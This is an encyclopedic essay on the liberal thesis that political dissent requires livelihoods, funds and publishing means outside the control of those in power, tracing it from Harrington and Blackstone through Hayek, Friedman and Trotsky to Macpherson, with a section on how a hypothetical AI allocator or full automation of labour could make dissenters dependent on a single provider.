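# Independent economic resources as a precondition for political dissent

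## What the thesis claims and the terms it uses

Suppose a bookkeeper lives in a town where one institution is the only employer, the only landlord and the owner of the only printing press. The bookkeeper comes to think that this institution has too much power and wants to say so in leaflets and at meetings. No law forbids this, but the bookkeeper depends on the institution for a salary, a flat and the printing of the leaflets. A manager who disliked the leaflets could stop them without a censor or the police, by ending the bookkeeper's job or lease.

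Many liberals, in the older sense of people who put individual liberty first and distrust concentrated power, have drawn a general lesson from situations like this one. Their thesis is that people can oppose those in power only if they can get a living, campaign funds and the means of publishing from sources that those in power do not control. The best-known version comes from the American economist Milton Friedman (1962), who argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* that competitive capitalism is a necessary condition of political freedom. The idea is older than the book. Friedman's essay version, also titled *Capitalism and Freedom* (1981) and reprinted from a 1961 magazine piece, credits the historian Lord Acton and the economists Henry Simons and Friedrich Hayek.

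*Dissent* means public, organized opposition to those who hold power, including advocacy of a different economic or political system. It does not include private complaints. *Independent resources* are income, money and equipment that the authority being opposed cannot withhold or take away at will.

The words "at will" are essential because they limit the thesis to income that lasts only as long as somebody in office is content. A tax on all wages at a published rate is different, since it applies to the government's critics and everyone else alike, and nobody's pay depends on an official's opinion of them. Friedman wrote in another essay that when economic and political power are in the same hands, the goodwill of the powerful is the only protection left.

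Whether a resource is independent also depends on whom the dissenter opposes. A supermarket cashier's wage is independent in a campaign against the government but not in one against the supermarket. The reverse is true for a tax inspector, whose employer is the government.

### Livelihood, campaign funds and means of publishing

A *livelihood* is the income or goods that a person lives on. *Campaign funds* are the money or goods that a movement spends on meetings, staff, publications and organizing. The *means of publishing* are whatever carries a message to other people. When Friedman was writing, these were paper, presses, halls and the post, and they now also include servers, networks and computing power. A person or movement can lack one of these three resources and still have the others. For example, a professor with tenure may have a safe salary but no money to rent a hall, and a well-funded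 party may find that no printer or hosting company will serve it.

These resources also differ in how many people need them. Everyone who joins a movement needs a livelihood, so a threat to livelihoods affects every potential recruit. Only the organizers need campaign funds, and a few donors may supply them. One willing printer can serve thousands of readers. A country can therefore have a lively underground press even when its people are too afraid of losing their jobs to join a movement.

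### How strong a claim

A condition is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and *sufficient* if it always brings the outcome about. Friedman claimed only necessity. His essay lists countries where private enterprise dominated the economy but politics was not free: Fascist Italy and Spain, Germany at various times, Japan before the two world wars, and Russia in the last decades of the tsars. His later lecture *Economic Freedom, Human Freedom, Political Freedom* (1991) adds ancient Greece and the American South before the Civil War, which both had slaves, along with South Africa and many Latin American countries. So Chile under General Pinochet, a dictatorship with free markets, does not refute the thesis, though it is a familiar objection. A counterexample would be a country with open opposition where nobody had independent resources.

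A harder case in the lecture is India, which by Friedman's own account had been a political democracy for over forty years, with rare exceptions, despite having very little economic freedom. Until shortly before he spoke, nobody there could set up an enterprise without a government license. He nonetheless repeated that capitalism is necessary, distinguishing a private market, which India had, from a free private market, which it lacked. This distinction preserves the claim but weakens it. If a heavily licensed private market is enough for four decades of elections, then democracy requires much less than competitive capitalism, perhaps only that many people have incomes the government does not pay.

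Hong Kong troubled Friedman because British colonial officials governed it and residents had almost no vote, yet on many visits he had seen no suppression of speech or of the press. He responded by separating human freedom, which includes speech, from political freedom, which he now tied to representation. Dissent consists mostly of speech and organization, so it can exist without elections. The thesis about dissent is therefore narrower than the more famous one about political freedom.

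The thesis also has a strong and a weak version, and its defenders often don't say which they mean. In the strong version, there is no dissent at all without independent resources. In the weak version, dissent without them is rarer, more damaging to dissenters and easier to stop. Friedman's writing supports both. His phrase "necessary condition" implies the strong version, but he admitted that he "cannot say that it is utterly impossible" for a socialist state to find some way to let people campaign for capitalism, only that the difficulties are real. He also treated freedom as a matter of degree when he wrote that unfree capitalist countries had left their citizens a good deal more of it than totalitarian ones, since even under the tsars some Russians could change jobs without official permission. In the other essay, he wrote that if government were the only employer, extreme views would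 carry a "prohibitive price", the loss of the chance to earn a living. A few people would still dissent despite that loss, which fits the weak version.

One well-documented movement with no independent resources would refute the strong version of the thesis. Testing the weak version requires comparisons, because a single movement could not refute it. For example, a study could compare more and less dependent people in the same country, or one country before and after its government took over most of the jobs.

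When dissidents appear where independent resources seem absent, a defender of the strong version can also count a borrowed typewriter or a cousin's spare room as the resource. Unless the defender fixes in advance how much counts, the claim cannot turn out false, and so it tells us little. The weak version is more serious. It is not trivial, because an opposition made up only of people willing to lose everything will be very small.

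### Private, plural and out of reach

Defenders of the thesis usually speak of "private property", a phrase that combines three features that resources can have separately. Resources are *private* when they belong to persons, firms or associations rather than the state. They are *plural* when several holders decide separately, so that a dissenter refused by one can still turn to another. They are *out of reach* when the authority that dissenters oppose cannot withhold or seize them at will.

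The resources can belong to someone other than the dissident. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek argued that a person with practically no property can be free in a modern society, provided that no single other agent has exclusive control of all the material means they need. His earlier *Road to Serfdom* (1944) gives the example of a member of a small religious or racial minority who owns nothing, but whose fellow members own enough to employ them. Hayek thought this person was freer than they would be with a nominal share in communal property and no private employers.

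Private ownership without plurality gives no such protection. Hayek's example is the owner of the last working spring in an oasis, whose neighbors must do whatever the owner demands to survive. He allowed that the manager of a mining town could be a similar tyrant. *Another Road to Serfdom*, a 2016 working paper, makes the common criticism that Hayek refused to consider any threat to freedom except state power and failed to see that any concentration of power is dangerous. This criticism has some force against the 1944 book, where Hayek insisted that a millionaire employer has far less power over a person than the most minor official backed by the state. In this form, it fails against the later book, which includes the spring and mining town examples. A narrower criticism survives, because Hayek considered cases like the mining town rare exceptions in a prosperous competitive society, and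 how rare they are is a question of fact.

Plural private ownership can also fail to protect dissent if the government has power over every owner. India's licenses are a mild example. Hayek gave a more severe one in *The Road to Serfdom*, where he judged that a badly paid unskilled worker in Britain had more freedom to shape his life than many small entrepreneurs in Germany, who owned their businesses but could be told by the government how to run them.

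Conversely, a resource can be out of the government's reach even if it has only one source or is public. A dissident's only patron may live abroad, where the home government cannot touch the money. People have a right to some public services, and Hayek mentions the historical importance of assured access to the King's highway. He also thought the best way to curb a monopolist with coercive power was probably to require it to offer all customers the same terms, which removes its discretion without ending the monopoly.

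The thesis has different implications depending on which feature of independent resources protects dissenters. If it is private ownership, no public scheme can replace it. If it is plurality, several public bodies that decide separately might protect dissenters as well as several firms would. If it is enough that dissenters' resources cannot be taken away, a single provider could in principle support its own opponents, as long as it really could not refuse them.

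### Sole providers and the AI allocator

A *command economy* is one in which the state owns most enterprises and directs production and supply by plan, as in the Soviet Union. A *sole provider* is an authority from which a person must obtain all or nearly all goods and income. Either can exist without the other. A mining company can be a sole provider inside a market economy, while people in a command economy who trade on the side or grow their own food have another source, even if it is small. An *AI allocator* is an AI system that decides who receives every good and service in an economy, including the means of publishing and organizing, so it would be a sole provider for everyone.

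The AI allocator is hypothetical. People discuss it because better AI reopens the question of whether a central planner could direct a modern economy. A standard explanation for the failure of central planning in the twentieth century is that human planners could not gather and process enough data. The legal scholar Edward Parson explores how AI might change this argument in a thought experiment, *Max* (2020).

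Efficiency may not settle whether an automated economy would have one planner or many competing agents. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) describes production with no human workers or managers and applies a theorem of the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. The model treats production as a set of processes, each of which turns some goods into others, and the aim is to maximize what consumers get, weighted by market prices. A plan meets the basic condition for an optimum exactly when the intermediate goods can be priced so that every running process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. In this sense, central optimization and profit-seeking by separate agents are equivalent. But the equivalence concerns output, and a dissident who needs paper is in a very different position with one supplier than with fifty, even if the same amount of paper would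 be produced. Consumers in the model also still choose and pay for what they want, so it does not extend to an allocator that decides who gets what.

Simulations leave the same gap. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) examines a synthetic benchmark in which a computational planner beat two market-like systems in every simulated world and under every attack. The paper also lists the planner's built-in advantages. The planner used the network of links between industries while the firms did not, roughly 41 percent of sectors could lack a firm, and the benchmark fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. Because of that last assumption, the benchmark cannot test whether a planner would cut off its critics.

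The thesis about dissent therefore does not depend on planners being inefficient. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), which examines whether the case for markets and democracy holds into the far future, focuses mainly on how markets aggregate information, allocate goods and foster innovation. A superb planner might match markets in all three respects, but the bookkeeper's problem would remain.

Full automation of labor raises that problem even without a planner, because most people's independent resource is a wage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, and that labor's share of American output has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. If AI replaced that labor, money would by default no longer go mainly to workers. Workers would also lose the power to strike, and a state funded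 by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens were represented.

The remaining resources would be much more concentrated. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, observe that labor is naturally dispersed because everyone has exactly one brain, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and inherit it. They cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded stock, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything.

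A falling labor share does not necessarily eliminate wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites a model by Ray and Mookherjee in which labor's share goes to zero while real wages rise without bound, so workers would keep an income of their own. In the paper's own model, as automation nears completion, total labor income and the number of jobs that people still fill shrink at the same rate. The second case is the one that matters here, because most people would then have no wage. It is unclear how likely any of this is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats an AI-driven concentration of the world economy that breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, and says that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

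The end of wages would not automatically produce an AI allocator either. Growiec and colleagues survey replacements for wages, including universal basic capital, which would spread ownership of capital across the population, and a universal basic income, which the state could finance from taxes on capital. People with stakes in many separate firms would still have several sources of income, but people who lived on one monthly payment from one authority would have a sole provider, whether officials or software ran it.

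## Why power over a livelihood was thought to be power over opinion

Long before the debate between capitalism and socialism, people feared that those who depend on others for a living would also take their opinions from them. James Harrington wrote in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that a person who lacks bread "is his servant that will feed him", and that a man who feeds a whole people rules them.

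Harrington turned this into a theory of government. He argued that if one man owns about three quarters of the land, the country will be an absolute monarchy, as he took the Ottoman Empire to be. If the nobility owns that share, it will be a mixed monarchy, and if ordinary people own so much that no small group outweighs them, it will be a commonwealth. Rulers can use force to maintain a government that doesn't match the distribution of land, but not for long. Thomas Hobbes had based government on armed force, and Harrington replied that an army has to be fed, so it depends on whoever owns the land.

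This theory is about classes and regimes. Harrington came closer to individuals in a collection of aphorisms, *A System of Politics* (in J. G. A. Pocock's 1992 edition), where he wrote that a man who cannot live upon his own "must be a servant", while one who can "may be a freeman". On this wording, property is necessary for freedom but not sufficient, and Friedman's claim has the same form. Harrington observed that a man with enough to live on might still become a servant to save his own money. He also wrote that an eldest brother who owns so much that the others need him for their livelihood is a prince among them, whereas brothers with roughly equal shares form a commonwealth.

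### Exclude the dependent, or end the dependence

If dependent people cannot act on their own opinions, a constitution can keep them out of politics or try to make them independent. Harrington's imagined commonwealth did both. Servants were not citizens while they remained servants, and a law limited the concentration of land so that many people could live off their own.

The English jurist William Blackstone, in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), defended the property qualification for voters because very poor people are "esteemed to have no will of their own". He thought they would be tempted to cast their votes under someone else's influence, so letting them vote would give more power to the rich and the cunning. He conceded that if everyone were likely to vote freely, every member of the community should have a vote, however poor. His case therefore rested entirely on other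 people's power over the poor, and here he feared the power of private patrons.

The property test Blackstone defended was a poor measure of independence. County voters needed freehold land worth forty shillings, or two pounds, a year. In the fifteenth century, that income could buy the necessaries of life and so make the landowner independent. The law still required only two pounds in Blackstone's day, although he estimated that the equivalent sum had risen to twenty.

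Parliament also worried about dependence on the Crown. Blackstone listed many revenue officers among the people who could not sit in the House of Commons, along with anyone who held a Crown pension "during pleasure" or for a term of years. He did not list people with pensions for life, perhaps because the Crown could not threaten to end them.

Landlords and employers could punish a vote only if they knew how their dependents had voted. Britain made voting secret in 1872, which made it much safer for a tenant to defy a landlord at the polls. Secrecy cannot protect dissent in the same way, because leaflets and meetings have to be public to have any effect.

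Property qualifications for voting were everywhere in Britain and its American colonies, according to *The Social Conditions of Freedom*, a textbook chapter, and many people there considered even ordinary wage work disreputable. Jefferson wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) that dependence "begets subservience and venality" and makes people fit tools for the ambitious. He put his hopes in farmers who owned their land. His 1776 draft constitution for Virginia kept a property qualification for most voters but promised fifty acres, more than enough to qualify, to every adult who had less. Jefferson's own independence, like that of other planters, depended on the labor of enslaved people.

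Jefferson's idea of dependence was also broader than that of later liberals. He thought tradesmen were in danger because they lived on the "casualties and caprice of customers". But he ignored the difference between depending on many people and depending on one. A shopkeeper with five hundred customers can risk offending one of them, but a farmer who sells a whole crop to one merchant may not be able to take that risk.

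In *Federalist No. 79* (1788), Alexander Hamilton wrote that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." He was discussing federal judges, whose salaries come from the legislature they are supposed to check. Some states had promised their judges "permanent" salaries, but legislatures had found ways to evade the promise. The new Constitution therefore let Congress raise a sitting judge's salary but never cut it. Hamilton explained that a fixed salary might become inadequate over a lifetime in office, whereas a president's could stay fixed for a four-year term.

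A judge can thus live on public money and still rule against the people who approved it. The protection is incomplete, because a judge may hope for a raise and inflation can erode a salary that Congress leaves unchanged. It also covers few officials, and it works only if Congress obeys the Constitution or someone can force it to. Even so, it is an early example of public income that the payer is forbidden to cut.

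When the English writer Hilaire Belloc published *The Servile State* in 1912, most people in Britain lived on wages. Belloc argued that a society in which everyone is politically free but only a few own the means of production cannot last, because the majority have no security. He expected reformers to guarantee a subsistence without redistributing ownership, and the law to compel workers to work for the owners in return. Belloc called this servile, and thought attempts at socialism would end in it too. He proposed spreading property widely enough for families to support themselves. Hayek later opened a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* with Belloc's remark that control of production is control of human life itself.

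### Trotsky's sentence and Hayek's version of it

The best-known statement of the premise comes from Leon Trotsky, a communist who had helped to found the Soviet state, lost the struggle for power to Stalin and gone into exile. In *The Revolution Betrayed*, Trotsky (1937) described a purge in late 1935 and early 1936 in which the party expelled hundreds of thousands of members, including tens of thousands of alleged Trotskyists. The police arrested the most active at once, and Stalin used the party newspaper *Pravda* to advise local bodies not to give work to the rest. Where the state is the only employer, Trotsky wrote, "this means death by slow starvation". He wrote that the old rule that whoever does not work shall not eat had been replaced by a new one, "who does not obey shall not eat".

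Hayek placed these lines from Trotsky at the head of another chapter, but in his version "opposition means death by slow starvation". The Russian text has "this measure" where Hayek has "opposition", according to *The Evil of Leon Trotsky Revisited*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Trotsky was therefore describing the effect of one policy in a country with one employer. Hayek's wording turns the sentence into a general law about all such countries.

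Trotsky would have rejected that law, because he wanted to keep the planned economy and remove the officials who ran it. He also called for freedom only for Soviet parties, as The Volokh Conspiracy points out. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2009) thinks Trotsky nonetheless meant what libertarians take him to mean, and adds that many of them repeat the line without knowing whose it is. FEE's condensed edition of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) introduces it with "It has been well said", without naming anyone.

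Caplan is right about the mechanism. In both Trotsky's version and Hayek's, advice not to hire someone is deadly only if nobody else is hiring. But Hayek's version leaves out the employer's decision to starve its opponents. A sole employer can do this but may not choose to, and Trotsky's evidence is about a government that had chosen to.

In the same chapter, Trotsky reported that the authorities prosecuted even relatives who helped exiles and punished mutual aid as conspiracy. He was a partisan writing from abroad about the treatment of his own supporters. But if his report was accurate, the state did not control everything, since some families and friends still had something to share. It would also mean that refusing people jobs was not enough to defeat the opposition, since the government thought it worth using the police to stop this help.

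### How divided ownership could protect people who own nothing

Harrington, Jefferson and Belloc all wanted citizens who could live on what they owned. Hayek thought this was no longer possible for most people, because the division of labor had left everyone dependent on others for almost everything. He argued in *The Road to Serfdom* for relying instead on many separate owners.

Hayek began by claiming that no ends are purely economic. People want money and goods to serve other ends, such as raising children, worshipping or printing a newspaper. An authority that controls all the means must therefore decide which of these ends to serve. It would be "the most powerful monopolist conceivable" and could discriminate between people as much as it liked.

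Many socialists replied that owners already held this power and that public ownership would merely transfer it to the community. Hayek answered that the transfer creates a new power. When a thousand employers decide separately, each can refuse to hire a given worker, but none can decide whether that worker has a job at all. A single authority in charge of all thousand could. This new power comes from combining them, so it would exist even if every individual decision stayed the same at first. In FEE's condensed version of his argument, Hayek concludes that decentralizing power reduces its total amount.

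The protection depends on owners acting independently and on job vacancies. Hayek stated the first condition himself. He also admitted that during long periods of mass unemployment, rejection by employers may feel much like rejection by a planner, though he thought there were better remedies than central direction.

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek accepted a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing for everyone. But he called it an important question whether people who rely on the community in this way should indefinitely have "all the same liberties as the rest", without saying which liberties he meant. This is close to Blackstone's reasoning, and it fits poorly in a book about how to keep dependence from taking away people's freedom. Hayek also repeated Hamilton's solution by making an exception for judges, who he said should have complete security because their independence is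 so important.

### The kind master

Hayek objected to the planner's power even before anyone had abused it. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit developed a similar concern into a theory, drawing on the tradition Harrington belonged to. For Pettit, freedom is *non-domination*, and people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. On the more familiar view, freedom is *non-interference*, and people are free to the extent that nobody obstructs or coerces them. A master who leaves a slave alone still dominates the slave. A tax law interferes with citizens, but on Pettit's view it does not dominate them if they can contest and change it.

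Suppose the institution in the bookkeeper's town has a director who has never punished a critic and never would. The bookkeeper uses the institution's press to print leaflets calling for the director's removal, and the salary arrives as usual. The bookkeeper is free to dissent if freedom means non-interference, but not if it means non-domination, because every leaflet still depends on the director's permission.

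But the leaflets do appear, so a reliably kind master would be a counterexample to the strong version of the thesis, whichever account of freedom is correct. Defenders of the thesis would have to argue that such masters do not exist or do not last, and that people who are unsure of a master's kindness keep quiet. Those are claims about how people behave, which a definition of freedom cannot establish.

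Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a version of the non-interference view, argue that an unused power does not necessarily reduce freedom. On their account, a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions the person could perform and how likely others are to prevent them. If the director tolerates only polite critics, the bookkeeper cannot both write rudely and keep the job, and is less free even without ever trying it and even if the director never punishes anyone. The non-interference view can therefore explain why dependents who fear punishment are less free. But if there is no chance of punishment, the bookkeeper has lost no options. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily subjugate his neighbors but dislikes the idea and goes off to live alone in the hills, and it is hard to say what the neighbors are then unfree to do.

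Pettit replies that this makes freedom too easy to get. If freedom consisted in a low risk of interference, dependents could make themselves freer by flattering their masters. Carter and Kramer can answer that flatterers also give up an option, namely keeping the master's favor without flattery. This seems a good answer, but it does not address Pettit's main point that people do not really control a choice they have only as long as someone else is willing to allow it. The bookkeeper has no way to insist on the director's kindness, however reliable it is.

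In practice the two sides are closer than they sound, because they disagree only about powers that are certain, or nearly certain, not to be used, and human directors rarely offer that certainty. A director may retire, or may tolerate a few leaflets but not a movement that is about to succeed. Carter and Kramer include these risks in their probabilities, so they too have a reason to want dissenters' resources out of the director's reach. The disagreement would matter more if people could build a provider whose conduct they could fix in advance.

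An absence of firings is weak evidence that an employer tolerates dissent. If nobody in a town has ever lost a job over a leaflet, the employer may be tolerant, or the employees may never have printed anything the employer would object to. Anyone measuring whether dependence on the state deters opposition faces the same ambiguity.

Pettit's account has trouble with power that is spread across many people. Fifty employers who could agree to blacklist the bookkeeper jointly have the power to interfere at will, though none has it alone. If every possible conspiracy counted as domination, nobody would be free. Republicans can avoid this by counting only groups that can act together, but then the bookkeeper's freedom depends on how easily employers can coordinate. Some republicans, including Pettit, also favor a basic income, which would let people leave any employer.

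## Friedman's argument about campaigning against a socialist state

Hayek had argued in general terms that a single owner of everything could shut a person out of everything. Friedman applied this argument to political campaigning. People in a capitalist country can openly campaign for socialism, which he took as a sign of its political freedom. By the same standard, people in a free socialist country would be able to campaign openly for capitalism. In his 1961 essay, he asked how a socialist society could make that possible.

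Friedman assumed, in the socialists' favor, that their leaders and the public sincerely want to allow campaigns against the state. In the version in his 1962 book, the campaigners also rely on persuasion rather than force. Any remaining obstacles should therefore come from the way the society organizes its economy.

### From a salary to a hall

A campaigner first has to earn a living. In a socialist state, everyone works for the government or depends on someone who does, so campaigners can earn a living only if the government keeps paying people who want to abolish the system it runs. Friedman thought this would take a "self-denying ordinance", a rule by which the government forbids itself to dismiss employees for subversive views. He pointed to the United States after the Second World War, where the hunt for communists in federal jobs had shown how hard it is for a government to tolerate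 radicals on its payroll. Even so, he called this "the least of the hurdles" and went on to assume it had been cleared.

Next, the campaigner needs money for meetings and publications. A socialist society might well have rich people, but Friedman expected nearly all of them to be senior officials or favored authors and actors. He could imagine a minor official advocating capitalism and keeping the job, but he found it almost incredible that the government would let its leading officials pay for the campaign. Small gifts from many people are no help at the start, because the campaigner needs money to persuade the donors first.

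Friedman argued that if a government noticed this problem and set up a fund for subversive campaigns, the fund would have to ration its money. If it paid everyone who asked, it would soon be empty, because if advocating radical causes pays well enough, the supply of advocates will be unlimited. If it paid only some, somebody in the government would have to decide which of the government's opponents deserved support. Friedman asked how they would decide but did not give an answer.

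Even a campaigner with plenty of money would have to persuade a government mill to sell paper, a government press to print on it, a government post office to deliver the printed material and a government agency to rent out a hall.

Friedman thought a capitalist society removes these obstacles without anyone planning it. A radical needs to convince only a few of its many rich people to provide money. Karl Marx, for example, lived partly on money from Friedrich Engels, a businessman with his own fortune. Often even that is unnecessary, because a publisher who thinks a book is nonsense will still print it if enough people are likely to buy it. Readers then fund the campaign in small sums, without first having to be converted. Someone selling paper neither knows nor cares whether the customer will use it to print the *Wall Street Journal* or the communist *Worker*.

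### The premises and their assumptions

The argument has six premises.

1. Nobody can campaign without a living, and in a socialist society every living comes from the state. This assumes that the state acts as one employer, so that a critic whom one office dismisses cannot find work at another.
2. A campaign needs money before it has supporters. This assumes that persuading people costs more than the first few converts can give.
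3. Only senior officials would be rich enough to start a campaign, and they would not pay for one. This assumes that none of them would want to, or that the government would stop any who did.
4. A public fund cannot fill the gap, because it would either run out of money or have to choose among its applicants. This assumes that no affordable rule for choosing is also fair to the government's opponents.
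5. Money is not enough when state agencies supply the paper, printing, post and halls. This assumes that the agencies find out what a customer wants to publish and are free to refuse.
6. In a market society, many backers, publishers and suppliers decide separately, and most of them want to make money. This assumes that they do not act together and that the government cannot put pressure on all of them.

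These premises imply that dissent under socialism would be very difficult, and Friedman concluded no more than that. He complained that no socialist who valued freedom had made "even a respectable start" on designing institutions to overcome the difficulty. Yet he opened the same chapter with a much stronger claim, that a socialist society "cannot also be democratic, in the sense of guaranteeing individual freedom".

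The thought experiment does not establish that thesis. When the Swedish economist Assar Lindbeck challenged it at a symposium in about 1986, Friedman answered that economic choice is part of individual freedom, so a system that denies it cannot guarantee individual freedom. This answer makes the thesis true almost by definition, but it does not help determine whether anyone in a socialist state could print a leaflet.

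### A job that the government cannot use as a threat

Friedman may have been too quick to treat the problem of dismissal as solved. A sole employer that never dismisses anyone still decides on promotions and transfers. Makovi (2016), in *Labor in a Planned Economy*, recounts an argument by Hayek and the economist John Jewkes that planners without a working price system have to assign people to jobs by compulsion. If they are right, the government could keep its promise never to dismiss critics and still send them to jobs in distant towns where their pamphlets would have no readers.

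After the Second World War, Britain's Labour government issued an order that gave it control over which jobs people could take. According to Friedman, the government hardly enforced the order and then repealed it because of public objections. The episode is evidence, as he argues, that planning and freedom conflict. It also shows a government with socialist aims giving up part of its plan rather than people's freedom to choose their jobs, although most people in Britain still had private employers.

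Sweden's high government spending is consistent with the first premise, because most Swedes could still find an employer other than the government. At the symposium, the American economist Gordon Tullock observed that around 65 percent of Sweden's national product passed through the government, with no visible loss of political freedom. Lindbeck pointed out that half of this money was transfer payments and that the state owned only about 7 percent of manufacturing. He saw no logical barrier to elections and free speech in a country where the state owned everything, but he expected people there to be afraid to use their free speech because the government would offer the only career.

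### Raising money from nothing

Small donations could start a campaign, despite Friedman's argument that campaigners need money to win supporters and supporters to raise money. Conversation is free, so a campaigner can win a few supporters without spending anything. Suppose they then pay 50 crowns for a thousand leaflets, which persuade five people to give 12 crowns each. The campaign now has 60 crowns and can print a slightly larger batch. It will keep growing as long as each batch brings in more than it costs. Friedman's argument does rule out starting with a mass campaign, and it explains why an unpopular cause might never grow, but a cause that wins converts cheaply could grow from small donations. How far real movements have depended on rich backers is a question for historians.

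Friedman's treatment of rich officials has a different weakness. He finds it incredible that an official would pay for capitalist propaganda and so help to abolish their own position, yet he accepts that Engels worked to abolish the source of his own fortune. Engels had no government salary to lose, whereas the official could lose everything by annoying a superior. But Friedman has already supposed that the government has stopped dismissing subversives. If that rule also covered senior officials and their donations, an eccentric one could do what Engels did. The chance would be small, because there would be few senior officials and the government would have chosen most of them for their loyalty.

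Friedman's own remarks suggest a way to reduce the rationing problem. He says in the book that people should make sacrifices for causes they believe in, and that the burden of advocating an unpopular cause need only be tolerable. A fund that paid for printing and halls but not salaries would require that kind of sacrifice and give opportunists little reason to apply.

The fund would probably still have too many applicants, but it could choose among them by a rule that did not require anyone to read the pamphlets. Several democracies already use formulas to subsidize parties. A rule that counted signatures would bring back the start-up problem, because a new cause has few supporters. A lottery would avoid this, but would give a crank the same chance as a serious movement. A government could still rewrite either rule, or cut the budget, once the opposition began to win. Friedman set aside this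 objection, which may be the most serious one to such a fund, by assuming a government that sincerely wants opposition.

### Buying paper from the state

One of the agencies on Friedman's list, a government post office, already delivered his American readers' mail. It ordinarily carried communist newspapers along with all the others, although in 1917 it had refused to carry a socialist magazine, *The Masses*. So a state monopoly can serve the government's opponents for years and then stop.

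Friedman's example of a refusal is the BBC, which he says kept Winston Churchill off the radio from 1933 until the war because Churchill's position was too controversial. This overstates the ban, as Churchill gave talks on the BBC in 1934. But the BBC had a monopoly, so a speaker it turned away had no other British station to try, though Churchill still had a seat in Parliament and newspapers that printed his articles. A private monopoly could also have refused him, so the case is better evidence against having one broadcaster than against public ownership.

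At the symposium, Lindbeck proposed letting individuals, organizations and parties own newspapers even if the state owned everything else. Someone asked, "Where would they get their paper from?" Lindbeck conceded that this was an open question.

The private seller in Friedman's example is harmless to dissidents because customers can buy paper without explaining what it is for. Customers of a state mill that sold to anyone at a published price wouldn't have to explain either. But if the price were so low that people wanted more paper than was available, someone would have to decide who got it, and the natural way to decide would be to ask what each applicant wanted it for. This would happen all the time in a command economy, where planners assign materials to particular uses. The fifth premise is therefore much stronger against planning by allocation than against state ownership as such. Even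 with a published price, though, the dissidents would depend on the government not ordering its own mill to turn them away.

### Why the number of backers matters

A radical is much more likely to find a backer when there are many potential backers who decide independently. Suppose each rich person has a one in a thousand chance of supporting some strange cause. If 5,000 rich people decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. With only twenty, it is about 2 percent. If all 5,000 follow the same leader, they are in effect making one decision, and the chance falls to one in a thousand. Owners sometimes do act together, as the Hollywood studios did when they blacklisted suspected communists.

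The calculation also shows why Friedman could not welcome every kind of inequality. He wrote that unequal wealth helps to preserve political freedom because it creates patrons, but if a handful of people come to own nearly everything, a radical has fewer potential patrons. *Friedman, Liberalism and the Meaning of Negative Freedom* (1998) argues that he overlooked how unrestricted accumulation of property may limit freedom, and that this omission undermines his claim that economic freedom is necessary for political freedom. The first point is a good one, but the second needs a further step, because a condition can be necessary even though it sometimes fails to protect anyone. To refute Friedman, a critic has to show that dissenters could find protection without private owners.

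### Macpherson and the will to tolerate opponents

The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson tried to show this in a 1968 article called "Elegant Tombstones", much of which is about coercion. Friedman had begun with households that can produce everything they need, and so trade only when it makes them better off. He then claimed that exchange in a modern economy is just as voluntary, provided that people can refuse any particular offer. Macpherson called this an elementary error. The households were safe from coercion because they could refuse to trade at all, whereas workers without capital can refuse only particular jobs and must still work for somebody.

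This objection is strong against the claim that capitalism coordinates people without coercion, but weaker against the argument about dissent. A bookkeeper who has to work for somebody can still campaign against the government as long as some employer does not mind. The objection is more serious when the campaign is against employers in general, because then every potential employer has a reason not to hire the bookkeeper.

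The economist Ronald Crowley (1969) defended Friedman in *A Comment on Professor Macpherson's Interpretation of Friedman's Capitalism and Freedom*. He argued that Friedman's case rests on the standard assumptions of microeconomics, including assumptions about perfect markets and the distribution of wealth, and that Macpherson had failed or refused to accept them. Where those assumptions fail, Crowley added, Friedman himself sees reasons for the state to act, if it can be shown to decide better than individuals would. Crowley thought Macpherson had answered an argument about efficiency with ethical objections and had barely addressed its weakest point, the effect of the distribution of wealth on people's ability to make decisions. In *Interpretation vs. Criticism*, Macpherson (1969) replied that he had tested the logic of specific arguments and had not needed to guess at unstated assumptions.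 He accused Crowley of criticizing things Macpherson had never written.

Crowley was right that the distribution of wealth is a weak point, as the arithmetic about backers shows. But efficiency is the wrong defense for the thought experiment, because Friedman was asking who could stop a campaign, and even a perfectly efficient paper mill could refuse to sell to the opposition.

Shiraishi's *Macpherson and Non-Market Democracy* summarizes Macpherson's two-part answer on socialism. One part is that a socialist state need not be the only employer, because it can hand over the management of industry to as many separate bodies as it likes. This directly challenges the first premise. But in the purge that Trotsky described, many local bodies could have hired the expelled, and Stalin advised them all not to. Separate managers therefore protect a dissident only if the central authorities cannot tell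 them whom to refuse.

Macpherson also gave three historical reasons why the socialist states of his time were repressive. They had begun in poor, largely illiterate societies that their governments were trying to industrialize quickly, they faced hostile Western powers, and they had come out of revolutions or civil wars, after which leaders tend to treat disagreement as treason. On his account, these conditions, rather than state ownership, made their governments unwilling to tolerate opponents.

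The historical evidence is inconclusive. Czechoslovakia and East Germany were industrial societies, and Czechoslovakia had been a democracy between the wars, yet both became repressive under communism. Soviet power helps to explain that, so they are not clean tests of state ownership either. Shiraishi adds a cause that Macpherson did not list separately, the lack of any experience of democracy in countries such as Russia and China. He also suggests that in a poor country where the party controls the only route to a good career, ambitious people join it for personal gain and then have positions to defend against any opposition. If so, state ownership can contribute to repression, because concentrated control of jobs can itself weaken the will to tolerate opponents.

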